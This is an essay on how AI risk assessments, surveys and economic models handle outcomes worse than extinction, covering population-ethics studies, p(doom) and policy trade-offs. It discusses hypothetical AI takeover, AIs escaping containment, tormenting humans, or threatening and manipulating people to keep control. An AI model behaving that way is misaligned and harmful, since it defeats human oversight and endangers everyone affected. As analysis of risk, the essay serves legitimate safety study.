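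Neither side's argument applies easily to an AI takeover. If an AI kept ordinary humans alive, they would have ordinary human pains and pleasures, and torment would probably be more intense than contentment. An AI building worker programs wouldn't be trying to maximise pleasure or pain, so we couldn't use Shulman's equality to infer what the programs felt, even if it is correct. That would depend on which feelings, if any, made them work well.

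### How much happiness people ask for

In the first study in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 474 Americans imagined a world in which happy times felt like falling in love and unhappy times felt like torture. They gave the percentage of happiness needed to make it better for the world to exist than not. On average, they required roughly three parts happiness to one part suffering: about 76 per cent happiness when each person was either always happy or always unhappy, and 75 per cent when everyone had a mixture of both.

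A second study, with 356 people, varied the intensity on a scale from −100 to +100:

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% |

Participants may have given suffering extra weight, or they may have pictured it as more intense. A third study tried to separate these explanations by telling 278 people that the feelings were mild and equally intense, so that an hour of each would feel neutral overall. The average fell to about 61 per cent, or one and a half parts to one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. A large minority therefore held a view very close to the symmetric one, and some of the apparent extra weight in the earlier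 studies probably came from people picturing the suffering as more intense.

Few participants seem to have held a threshold view. Anyone who did should have required 100 per cent of the people in the first study's imagined world to be happy, since the unhappy ones felt as if they were being tortured. The average and spread of the answers imply that at most about a third of participants gave that figure. The average participant accepted a world in which nearly a quarter of the people were in torment, a result surprising enough that it raises the question of how vividly participants imagined it.

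People also answered differently when asked about adding a person. In another study, 157 participants imagined a million people with neutral lives, joined by one newcomer whose happiness was either +100 or −100. They thought the happy newcomer improved the world about as much as the unhappy one made it worse. This conflicts with the belief that creating happy people is neutral while creating miserable people is bad.

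Responsibility may matter more than any of these details. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Caviola and colleagues also asked people how many happy people a new world would need for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create it. The average answer was roughly 100. The researchers also describe an earlier pilot study with only 14 participants, who could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused. When ten people would each get a minute of pleasure instead, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. People seem to demand more happiness as they become more directly responsible for the pain, from judging a world to creating one to hurting someone.

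Two reviewers criticised the main study in reports for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. David Reinstein summarised the reports. Stijn Bruers suspected that the wording produced the asymmetry. He thought that if researchers had asked how many unhappy people would make the world *negative* overall, participants might have required a clear majority of unhappy people too. The other reviewer objected that averaging very different moral positions may produce a position that nobody holds. In a later part of the study, fewer than half of participants noticed that two populations had the same total happiness.

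The studies are useful evidence against the idea that nearly everyone gives suffering overwhelming weight. They don't directly show how people would compare extinction with a bad future, because participants compared a mixed world with no world, a choice that didn't involve anyone dying. Reinstein reported that a search found no follow-up studies.

### The ruler who could end the world

R. N. Smart introduced the term "negative utilitarianism" and attacked the theory in a 1958 reply to Popper. Popper had written that pleasure cannot outweigh pain and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. Smart imagined a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. A negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to do it, since it would prevent all future human suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in 1955, against a theory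 of his own.

Threshold views face a similar objection, because some future person will almost certainly suffer unbearably. Weighted views do too if the weight is high enough. Mogensen suggests that a threshold could be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever cross it, but most real suffering would then fall below it.

Knutsson replies that symmetric utilitarianism has the same problem because it can imply that we should be replaced, as Hendrycks complained. Suppose humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the ruler could replace us with machines whose future would contain 150 and 40. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 90 to 110, so under symmetric utilitarianism the ruler should kill everyone and build the machines. Negative utilitarianism forbids this because suffering would rise from 10 to 40. Knutsson also finds killing to prevent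 suffering less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness. People put down animals in agony, but few would accept killing a contented animal to make room for a slightly happier one.

One objection is that negative utilitarianism recommends killing in many more situations than symmetric utilitarianism does, since it doesn't require a happier replacement. Knutsson replies that "more" is unclear until someone explains how to count possible situations. This is logically fair, but negative utilitarianism would still condemn almost any world we can realistically imagine, including very good ones. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that many of the usual objections apply to both theories but has looked for new ones that apply only to the negative version. Vinding replies that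 the symmetric theory faces worse versions of those too.

Knutsson's argument is therefore a good answer to a symmetric utilitarian who uses Smart's ruler to dismiss negative utilitarians. It doesn't answer someone who thinks killing everyone would be wrong whatever the totals, because that person can reject both theories. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on needs rather than pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

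### Why suffering-focused writers oppose hastening extinction

Writers who prioritize reducing suffering have several reasons not to try to cause extinction, and some of these reasons hold even if one fully accepts the writers' values.

An attempt to cause extinction could easily increase suffering. If only humans died, wild animals would keep suffering and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again, and a later civilisation might treat its victims worse than we would. Knutsson thinks extinction by AI could be even worse because the AI might create vastly more sentient beings.

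Another reason not to favour extinction is that people who care most about suffering need others' help to reduce it, and nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. Many people with other values will support them when they ask AI companies to avoid designs that might torment people, or ask governments to protect farm animals. Someone known to favour killing everyone would lose that support and make concern about suffering look dangerous.

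Moral uncertainty also counts against favouring extinction. Even a philosopher who is 80 per cent sure that happiness has no value has to allow a 20 per cent chance that extinction would destroy something of enormous value. Nobody would be left to correct that mistake, whereas survivors could still change their minds.

These reasons depend on circumstances, and Knutsson concedes that a utilitarian might one day be confident enough of the consequences to think that killing everyone was right. He also rejects the reply that good people would train themselves never to consider it, because the act could still be right under utilitarianism. A firmer answer comes from the philosopher Clark Wolf's proposal to combine negative utilitarianism with a theory of rights, under which policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. On such a view, killing people without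 their consent is wrong even when it would reduce suffering.

A ranking of outcomes is also not, by itself, a rule about what to do. Mogensen makes this point about the threshold view, which only ranks populations as better or worse. A doctor may believe that a patient who wants to live would be better off dead, but that belief doesn't entitle the doctor to kill the patient.

The claim that some futures are worse than extinction doesn't justify harming other people or oneself. Those futures may never happen, and one person's death wouldn't make them less likely. Anyone whose fear of such a future has led to thoughts of suicide should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust.

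## How risk assessments scale the downside

Someone who values a terrible survival at −1,000 can use that number only in a risk assessment that estimates how likely a terrible survival is. The best-known assessments estimate only the chance of extinction, or of extinction mixed with other disasters. Their downside scale, meaning the range of bad outcomes they can record, ends at extinction, so any worse outcome counts the same as extinction.

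### "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. For one question, respondents assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

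The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. But one researcher could have given 5 per cent to everyone dying in their sleep, and another could have given 5 per cent to an AI tormenting billions of people for centuries, and their answers would have looked the same. The "e.g." before extinction allowed either reading, though it probably made most people think of extinction and nothing worse.

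Each participant also answered one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and time limit in the 2023 question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

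These questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so a future where humans live in comfortable captivity counts toward the same percentage as one where they all die. The word "similarly" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the disempowerment is as permanent as extinction or that it is as bad.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first. And the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2 per cent, while the mean for all "extremely bad" outcomes was 9 per cent. Some respondents may think permanent disempowerment is bad but not extremely bad. Or they may have given each outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100 per cent among five.

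Grace and colleagues noticed that the medians were close and suggested that most of the "extremely bad" answers might refer to extinction or severe disempowerment rather than something milder. They didn't discuss whether some referred to something worse, and nobody can tell from the data.

The latest survey round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026, has the same limitation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. Portfolio warns that these aren't estimates of extinction alone. Only about a tenth of the people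 AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to an adapted version of the question, three times the researchers' figure. It attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers. Their agreement with the human median isn't much reassurance, since the models were trained on human writing that may have included reports of the earlier surveys.

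A question's phrasing can affect estimates even more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first gave examples of the odds of rare events.

### What people mean by p(doom)

In conversation, people in AI often reduce all this to a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect different outcomes.

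Several public estimates in 2026 put the chance of human extinction from AI near 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, while Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, compared it to a coin toss. The median in the latest AI Impacts survey is also 10 per cent, but that figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline.

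Paul Christiano, who thinks a takeover might well leave most people alive, sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The headline refers to extinction, but humanity could survive the loss of control he describes.

The forum post *Varieties of doom* objects that a single probability of doom combines outcomes that differ morally. Its writer used to give 12 per cent in private, then stopped giving a figure in public because nobody could tell what it covered. The post distinguishes seven kinds of doom. The mildest is a world where machines do everything better than people and leave them feeling useless. Others include extinction caused by AIs with minds rather like ours, extinction caused by a paperclip-maximising AI and, last on the list,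 torture.

To show that the differences matter, the writer imagines two buttons. One carries a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 95 per cent of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation, which might happen if humanity delayed AI for decades. The other carries a 10 per cent chance that AIs kill everyone and go on to build a civilisation 70 per cent as valuable as the one we would have built. The writer would press the AI button if the AIs were recognisably like us, and the war button if they only made paperclips.

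That preference is hard to derive from the numbers. If a good human future is worth 100, the war button is worth about 85. The AI button is worth more in both cases, 97 with good successors and 90 with paperclips, and it kills fewer people on average. But the writer is right that successors and paperclips are different outcomes, and calling both "doom" hides the difference between 97 and 90.

The writer also complains that people use p(doom) to win arguments. They ask someone for a number, and if the answer is 5 per cent, they accuse that person of gambling with everyone's lives by not supporting a ban on AI research. The writer compares this to asking somebody in 1900 about the greenhouse effect. Someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of disaster wouldn't have had to support a ban on industrial machines, because the right response depends on what the disaster is and what might prevent it.

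We can quickly tell from a single probability of doom whether someone takes the danger seriously. Someone who puts it at one in a million disagrees about something important with someone who puts it at one in three, even if neither has defined doom. But the number is much less useful for choosing between policies that prevent different kinds of catastrophe.

### Deaths and dollars

AI companies and lawmakers need definitions they can apply to particular products, so they tend to measure harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk", at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars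 of damage, from a single incident.

These figures are thresholds for action and don't rank the outcomes that exceed them. An AI that could torture all of humanity would injure far more than a few thousand people, so it would exceed OpenAI's threshold, as would one that could kill everyone. That may be enough for deciding whether to release a product, since the right response would be the same in both cases.

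The thresholds aren't enough for deciding which of two disasters to work harder to prevent. They also leave out victims who aren't people. A data centre full of suffering digital minds would involve no deaths and no injuries in the legal sense, and it could well be profitable.

Researchers who study larger disasters use the same kind of measure, with larger numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population but allows recovery. The chapter describes s-risks only in an optional note, and the highest level on its severity chart, which is taken from Bostrom, is "crushing".

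The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks mainly by cause: malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. This is a sensible way to organise prevention, since stopping a terrorist and fixing a faulty model are different jobs. But it doesn't help to rank outcomes, because each cause can lead to outcomes of any severity.

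Forecasters have begun to ask narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The institute has also asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A permanent tyranny that killed nobody would count towards the question about democracies but not the one about deaths.

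Forecasters could ask a similar question about the worst cases, such as how likely it is that most survivors of an AI takeover would rather be dead. Nobody could check the answers for a long time, but the same is true of questions about extinction.

### Economic models that set extinction at zero

Economists who weigh AI's benefits against its dangers have to assign extinction a value, and they usually choose zero. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

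In his simplest case, AI raises income by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep what they have gained. Life is worth 6 plus the natural logarithm of income, with today's income counted as 1, so life today is worth 6. (The 6 reflects how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.) Death is worth 0. If people run the AI for *T* years, the expected value is:

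e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

Jones's model multiplies the chance that everyone is still alive by how good life is if they are. The result is highest if people use the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer if still alive, but there is a one in three chance that everyone is dead. The expected value is 6.7, against 6 for never switching the AI on. In another of Jones's cases, extra income does less for people who are already rich, and they should stop after four or five years, with about a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

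Zero is a reasonable value for extinction, but the model has only one kind of catastrophe. Suppose, to extend it, that nine out of ten catastrophes kill everyone and the tenth leaves people in torment worth −60. The average catastrophe is then worth −6, and the expected value becomes:

e^(−0.01*T*) × (12 + 0.1*T*) − 6

This falls from the first year, so people should never switch the AI on. The chance of a catastrophe is still 1 per cent a year, but changing what happens in a tenth of the catastrophes has cut the best length of time to run the AI from 40 years to zero.

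Treating every catastrophe as extinction makes AI look too safe if some catastrophes are worse than death, but too dangerous if many are milder. For example, if a catastrophe left people in a comfortable captivity worth 2 instead of killing them, the best stopping time would be 60 years.

### Describing the endpoints separately

One way to improve risk assessments is to assess different catastrophes separately instead of adding them together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and the loss of any meaningful human influence over the future. They want anyone who claims that AI could cause one of these to say which, and to explain why nobody could prevent or reverse it. For instance, evidence that AI could wreck the world economy isn't evidence that it could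 kill the last survivors on remote islands.

These risk assessments also separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide AI disaster and an 80 per cent chance that humanity would avoid all three endpoints if it happened. The disaster then contributes 2 percentage points of existential risk. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people gradually lose all influence without any disaster, the total is 5 per cent. Better food stores and backup power might reduce the risk from the disaster, but they would not reduce the risk from a gradual loss of influence.

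This is a clear improvement on p(doom), but none of the three endpoints measures how anyone's life feels to them. The table adds a column for this.

| Future | Humans survive | Civilisation can continue | Humans have influence | How lives feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction, nothing afterwards | No | No | No | No lives |
| Comfortable human zoo | Yes | Yes | No | Good |
| AI torments everyone in a working society | Yes | Yes | No | Terrible |
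| Humans thrive on the work of suffering programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good for humans, terrible for the programs |

Without the last column, the zoo and the torment are identical, and the future with suffering programs isn't a catastrophe at all.

Sienicki and Sienicki do allow for differences in severity. They define expected loss as the probability of an endpoint multiplied by the average loss if it happens, where a loss can't be negative. Losses have no upper limit, so an outcome can count as worse than extinction. If a flourishing future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, extinction is a loss of 100 and a torment worth −1,000 is a loss of 1,100. But they deliberately leave those values to others, so whoever uses the formula has to enter the larger loss. Adding a fourth endpoint for extreme suffering, whoever the victims are, would make that loss harder to forget.

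### Three policies on two scales

The floor matters most when an assessment has to choose between policies. Suppose a flourishing future is worth +100, extinction 0 and a future of extreme suffering −1,000, and a government can afford only one of three policies:

- **Better containment** stops some AIs that would have escaped and killed everyone. It moves 1 percentage point of probability from extinction to flourishing.
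- **Safer failure** keeps early AIs from learning which outcomes are worse than death, as Yudkowsky recommended, so that a fault which would have led to torment leads to extinction. It moves 0.1 of a point from extreme suffering to extinction.
- **Partial alignment** gives human values to some AIs that would otherwise have killed everyone out of indifference. It also takes 1 point from extinction, but the AIs learn those values well enough only 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are near misses that cause extreme suffering.

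Better containment gains 1 per cent of 100 and safer failure gains 0.1 per cent of 1,000, so each gains 1.0. Partial alignment gains 0.9 from the cases that go well and loses 1.0 from those that don't, so it makes the future worse by 0.1.

| Policy | Suffering worth −1,000 | Suffering worth −100 | Floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better containment | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Safer failure | +1.0 | +0.1 | 0 |
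| Partial alignment | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

With a floor at zero, partial alignment looks nearly as good as better containment, and safer failure appears to have no benefit. P(doom) gives much the same result if it counts both extinction and suffering as doom. It falls by 1 point under better containment, 0.9 of a point under partial alignment, and not at all under safer failure. A p(doom) that counts only extinction is even more misleading, because it *rises* by 0.1 of a point under safer failure, which makes that policy look harmful.

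The floor doesn't mislead much in the −100 column, where extreme suffering is only as bad as flourishing is good. Partial alignment is worth +0.8 there, close to the floored score of +0.9. The policy is worth having as long as extreme suffering is less than nine times as bad as flourishing is good. A government therefore only has to decide whether the value of extreme suffering is above or below −900, and people with different views about suffering will disagree about that.

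The result depends as much on the 10 per cent share of near misses as on the −1,000. If near misses made up 5 per cent of the rescued cases, partial alignment would gain 0.95 and lose 0.5, so it would be worth having even at −1,000. Nobody knows the real share, and an assessment that scores no outcome below zero gives no reason to find out, because the total would be positive whether the share was 5 per cent or 50.

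### Tiny chances of vast harm

Without a floor, a very unlikely future can dominate the assessment if it is bad enough. Suppose somebody describes a future worth −1,000,000,000,000 that has a one in a billion chance of happening. On the scale above, it contributes −1,000, ten times the magnitude of a flourishing future that is certain. It would outweigh almost everything else, and people could win any argument about priorities by imagining something even worse.

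Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to create 10³⁰ suffering minds unless you give him £5. Even if you think there is only a one in 10²⁰ chance that he can do it, the expected number of victims is 10¹⁰. That is more than the number of people alive, yet it seems absurd to pay him.

The same thing happens at the top of the scale, because people who count happy future lives may find that there could be so many that even a minute chance of saving them outweighs any ordinary good. Someone who accepts that reasoning for extinction can't reject it for suffering just because the values are negative. This is a reply to people who want to limit how bad an outcome can be rated but not how good, though not to those who want both limits.

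A risk assessment could keep very unlikely outcomes from dominating by limiting its scale to, say, −1,000 to +1,000. An outcome with a one in a billion chance would then contribute at most a millionth of a point. But a century of torment for everyone might score the same as a million years of it. Like the lowest score in health surveys, that limit would come from the method rather than from the suffering itself.

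Another proposal is to ignore very small chances. The cut-off should apply to the total chance of extreme suffering, not to each way it could happen, because many small chances can add up to a large one, as they do for threshold views.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous outcomes has a consequence that is hard to accept. Their example uses extra years of happy life, but the argument also applies to pain. Compare a certain day of agony with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten days. The ten days seem worse, because the chance has hardly fallen. A slightly smaller chance of a hundred days seems worse still. After 50,000 such steps, the chance is below one in 10²¹. Either this tiny chance of vastly longer agony is worse than a certain day of it, or at some step a tenfold increase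 in agony fails to outweigh a tiny drop in probability, or each step can be worse than the one before without the last being worse than the first.

We can deal with most real cases without solving the paradox, because tiny chances usually come with hardly any evidence. The stranger might be as likely to create the victims if you pay him as if you don't, in which case paying the £5 doesn't reduce the expected harm. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that not every imaginable AI scenario deserves equal priority, and that the quality of the evidence, the plausibility of the causes and the other uses of the money all matter. Framing effects are another reason for caution. If rewording a question can change people's estimates by a factor of nearly a million, multiplying those estimates by an enormous harm gives a number that is mostly noise.

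The objection also applies only if the chance is tiny. The policy example depended on a tenth of a percentage point, or one in a thousand, and no airline would fly a plane with that chance of crashing. Published opinions about s-risks are too rough to show whether the true figure is above or below that. A reasonable assessment could state the probability and severity separately, describe how good the evidence for each is, and test several values for severity to see whether the best policy changes.

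### Should public warnings mention suffering?

Deciding whether to tell the public that AI might do something worse than kill them is harder than adding a column to an expert risk table, because the public could be frightened. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post, argues that experts should tell them. It claims that warnings of extinction have failed because leaders have grown used to hearing them about nuclear war and climate change. It proposes that journalists ask the heads of AI companies for their "P(suffering)" as well as their p(doom).

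The post compares this to the fear of hell. Medieval nobles knew they would die, but the prospect of endless pain afterwards made them pay for cathedrals and monasteries and go on crusades. The post also suggests that leaders treat the power to kill everyone as a weapon they must get before their rivals do, but might feel differently about a machine that could keep their own children in pain.

Its most interesting argument is about selfish leaders who are getting old. Suppose such a leader can expect ten more good years if AI develops slowly, and values them at 10. If he races ahead, he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will let him live for centuries, worth 100, and an 80 per cent chance that it will kill him, worth 0. Racing is worth 20 to him, so he races. Now suppose that 5 of those 80 percentage points are torment worth −1,000 instead of death. Racing is then worth −30, so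 he should slow down. If the scale stopped at zero, torment would count the same as death and he would still race.

People who replied to the post weren't convinced. One doubted that warnings fail because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" doesn't sound bad enough. They added that a campaign about s-risks would be harder to justify because s-risks are more speculative than extinction. They also said that talk of hell would make it easier to dismiss the whole subject as religion. The post's writer answered that religious language might help with the Trump administration, and that when Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the US Senate about extinction, people thought he was talking about jobs.

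In another exchange, a reader said that many people treat climate change as an extinction threat and that this seems to motivate them. The writer replied that Republicans detest movements such as Extinction Rebellion. The reader also thought complaints about data centres' water use get attention because the water is measurable and people are using it now. S-risks are neither measurable nor present, so by that standard they would make an even worse campaign issue than extinction.

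Polling supports the first reader's doubt. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey in which 53 per cent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Most adults already consider a terrible outcome plausible and carry on as before, perhaps because they don't know what they could do about it. A nobleman who feared hell, by contrast, could pay for a chapel and be told by a priest that it helped.

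The comparison with hell is worrying in other ways. Fear of damnation also sent armies to kill strangers in the crusades, which the post counts among the successes of that fear. Frightened leaders might make equally bad decisions about AI. The post says that aligning just one AI could do more harm than good, because other AIs could then torture people to blackmail it. A minister who took that seriously might cut the budget for safety research. Vivid descriptions of endless torment could also greatly distress people who have no influence over AI.

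No experiment compares the two kinds of warning, so both sides are guessing about what would work. Whatever the answer, a campaign should be honest. Extreme suffering is less likely than extinction, according to the post, and a campaign that left this out would mislead people. Calling extinction the worst possible outcome would also mislead them, though less seriously.

The post makes a better case for addressing suffering in rules than in slogans. There may never be agreement about the probability of extinction, but regulators can test whether an AI threatens people or manipulates their emotions to keep control of them. The post proposes treating that behaviour as a failure in itself, not just as a sign of something worse to come. A company could adopt such a rule without believing in s-risks, since it wouldn't want its products to threaten customers anyway.
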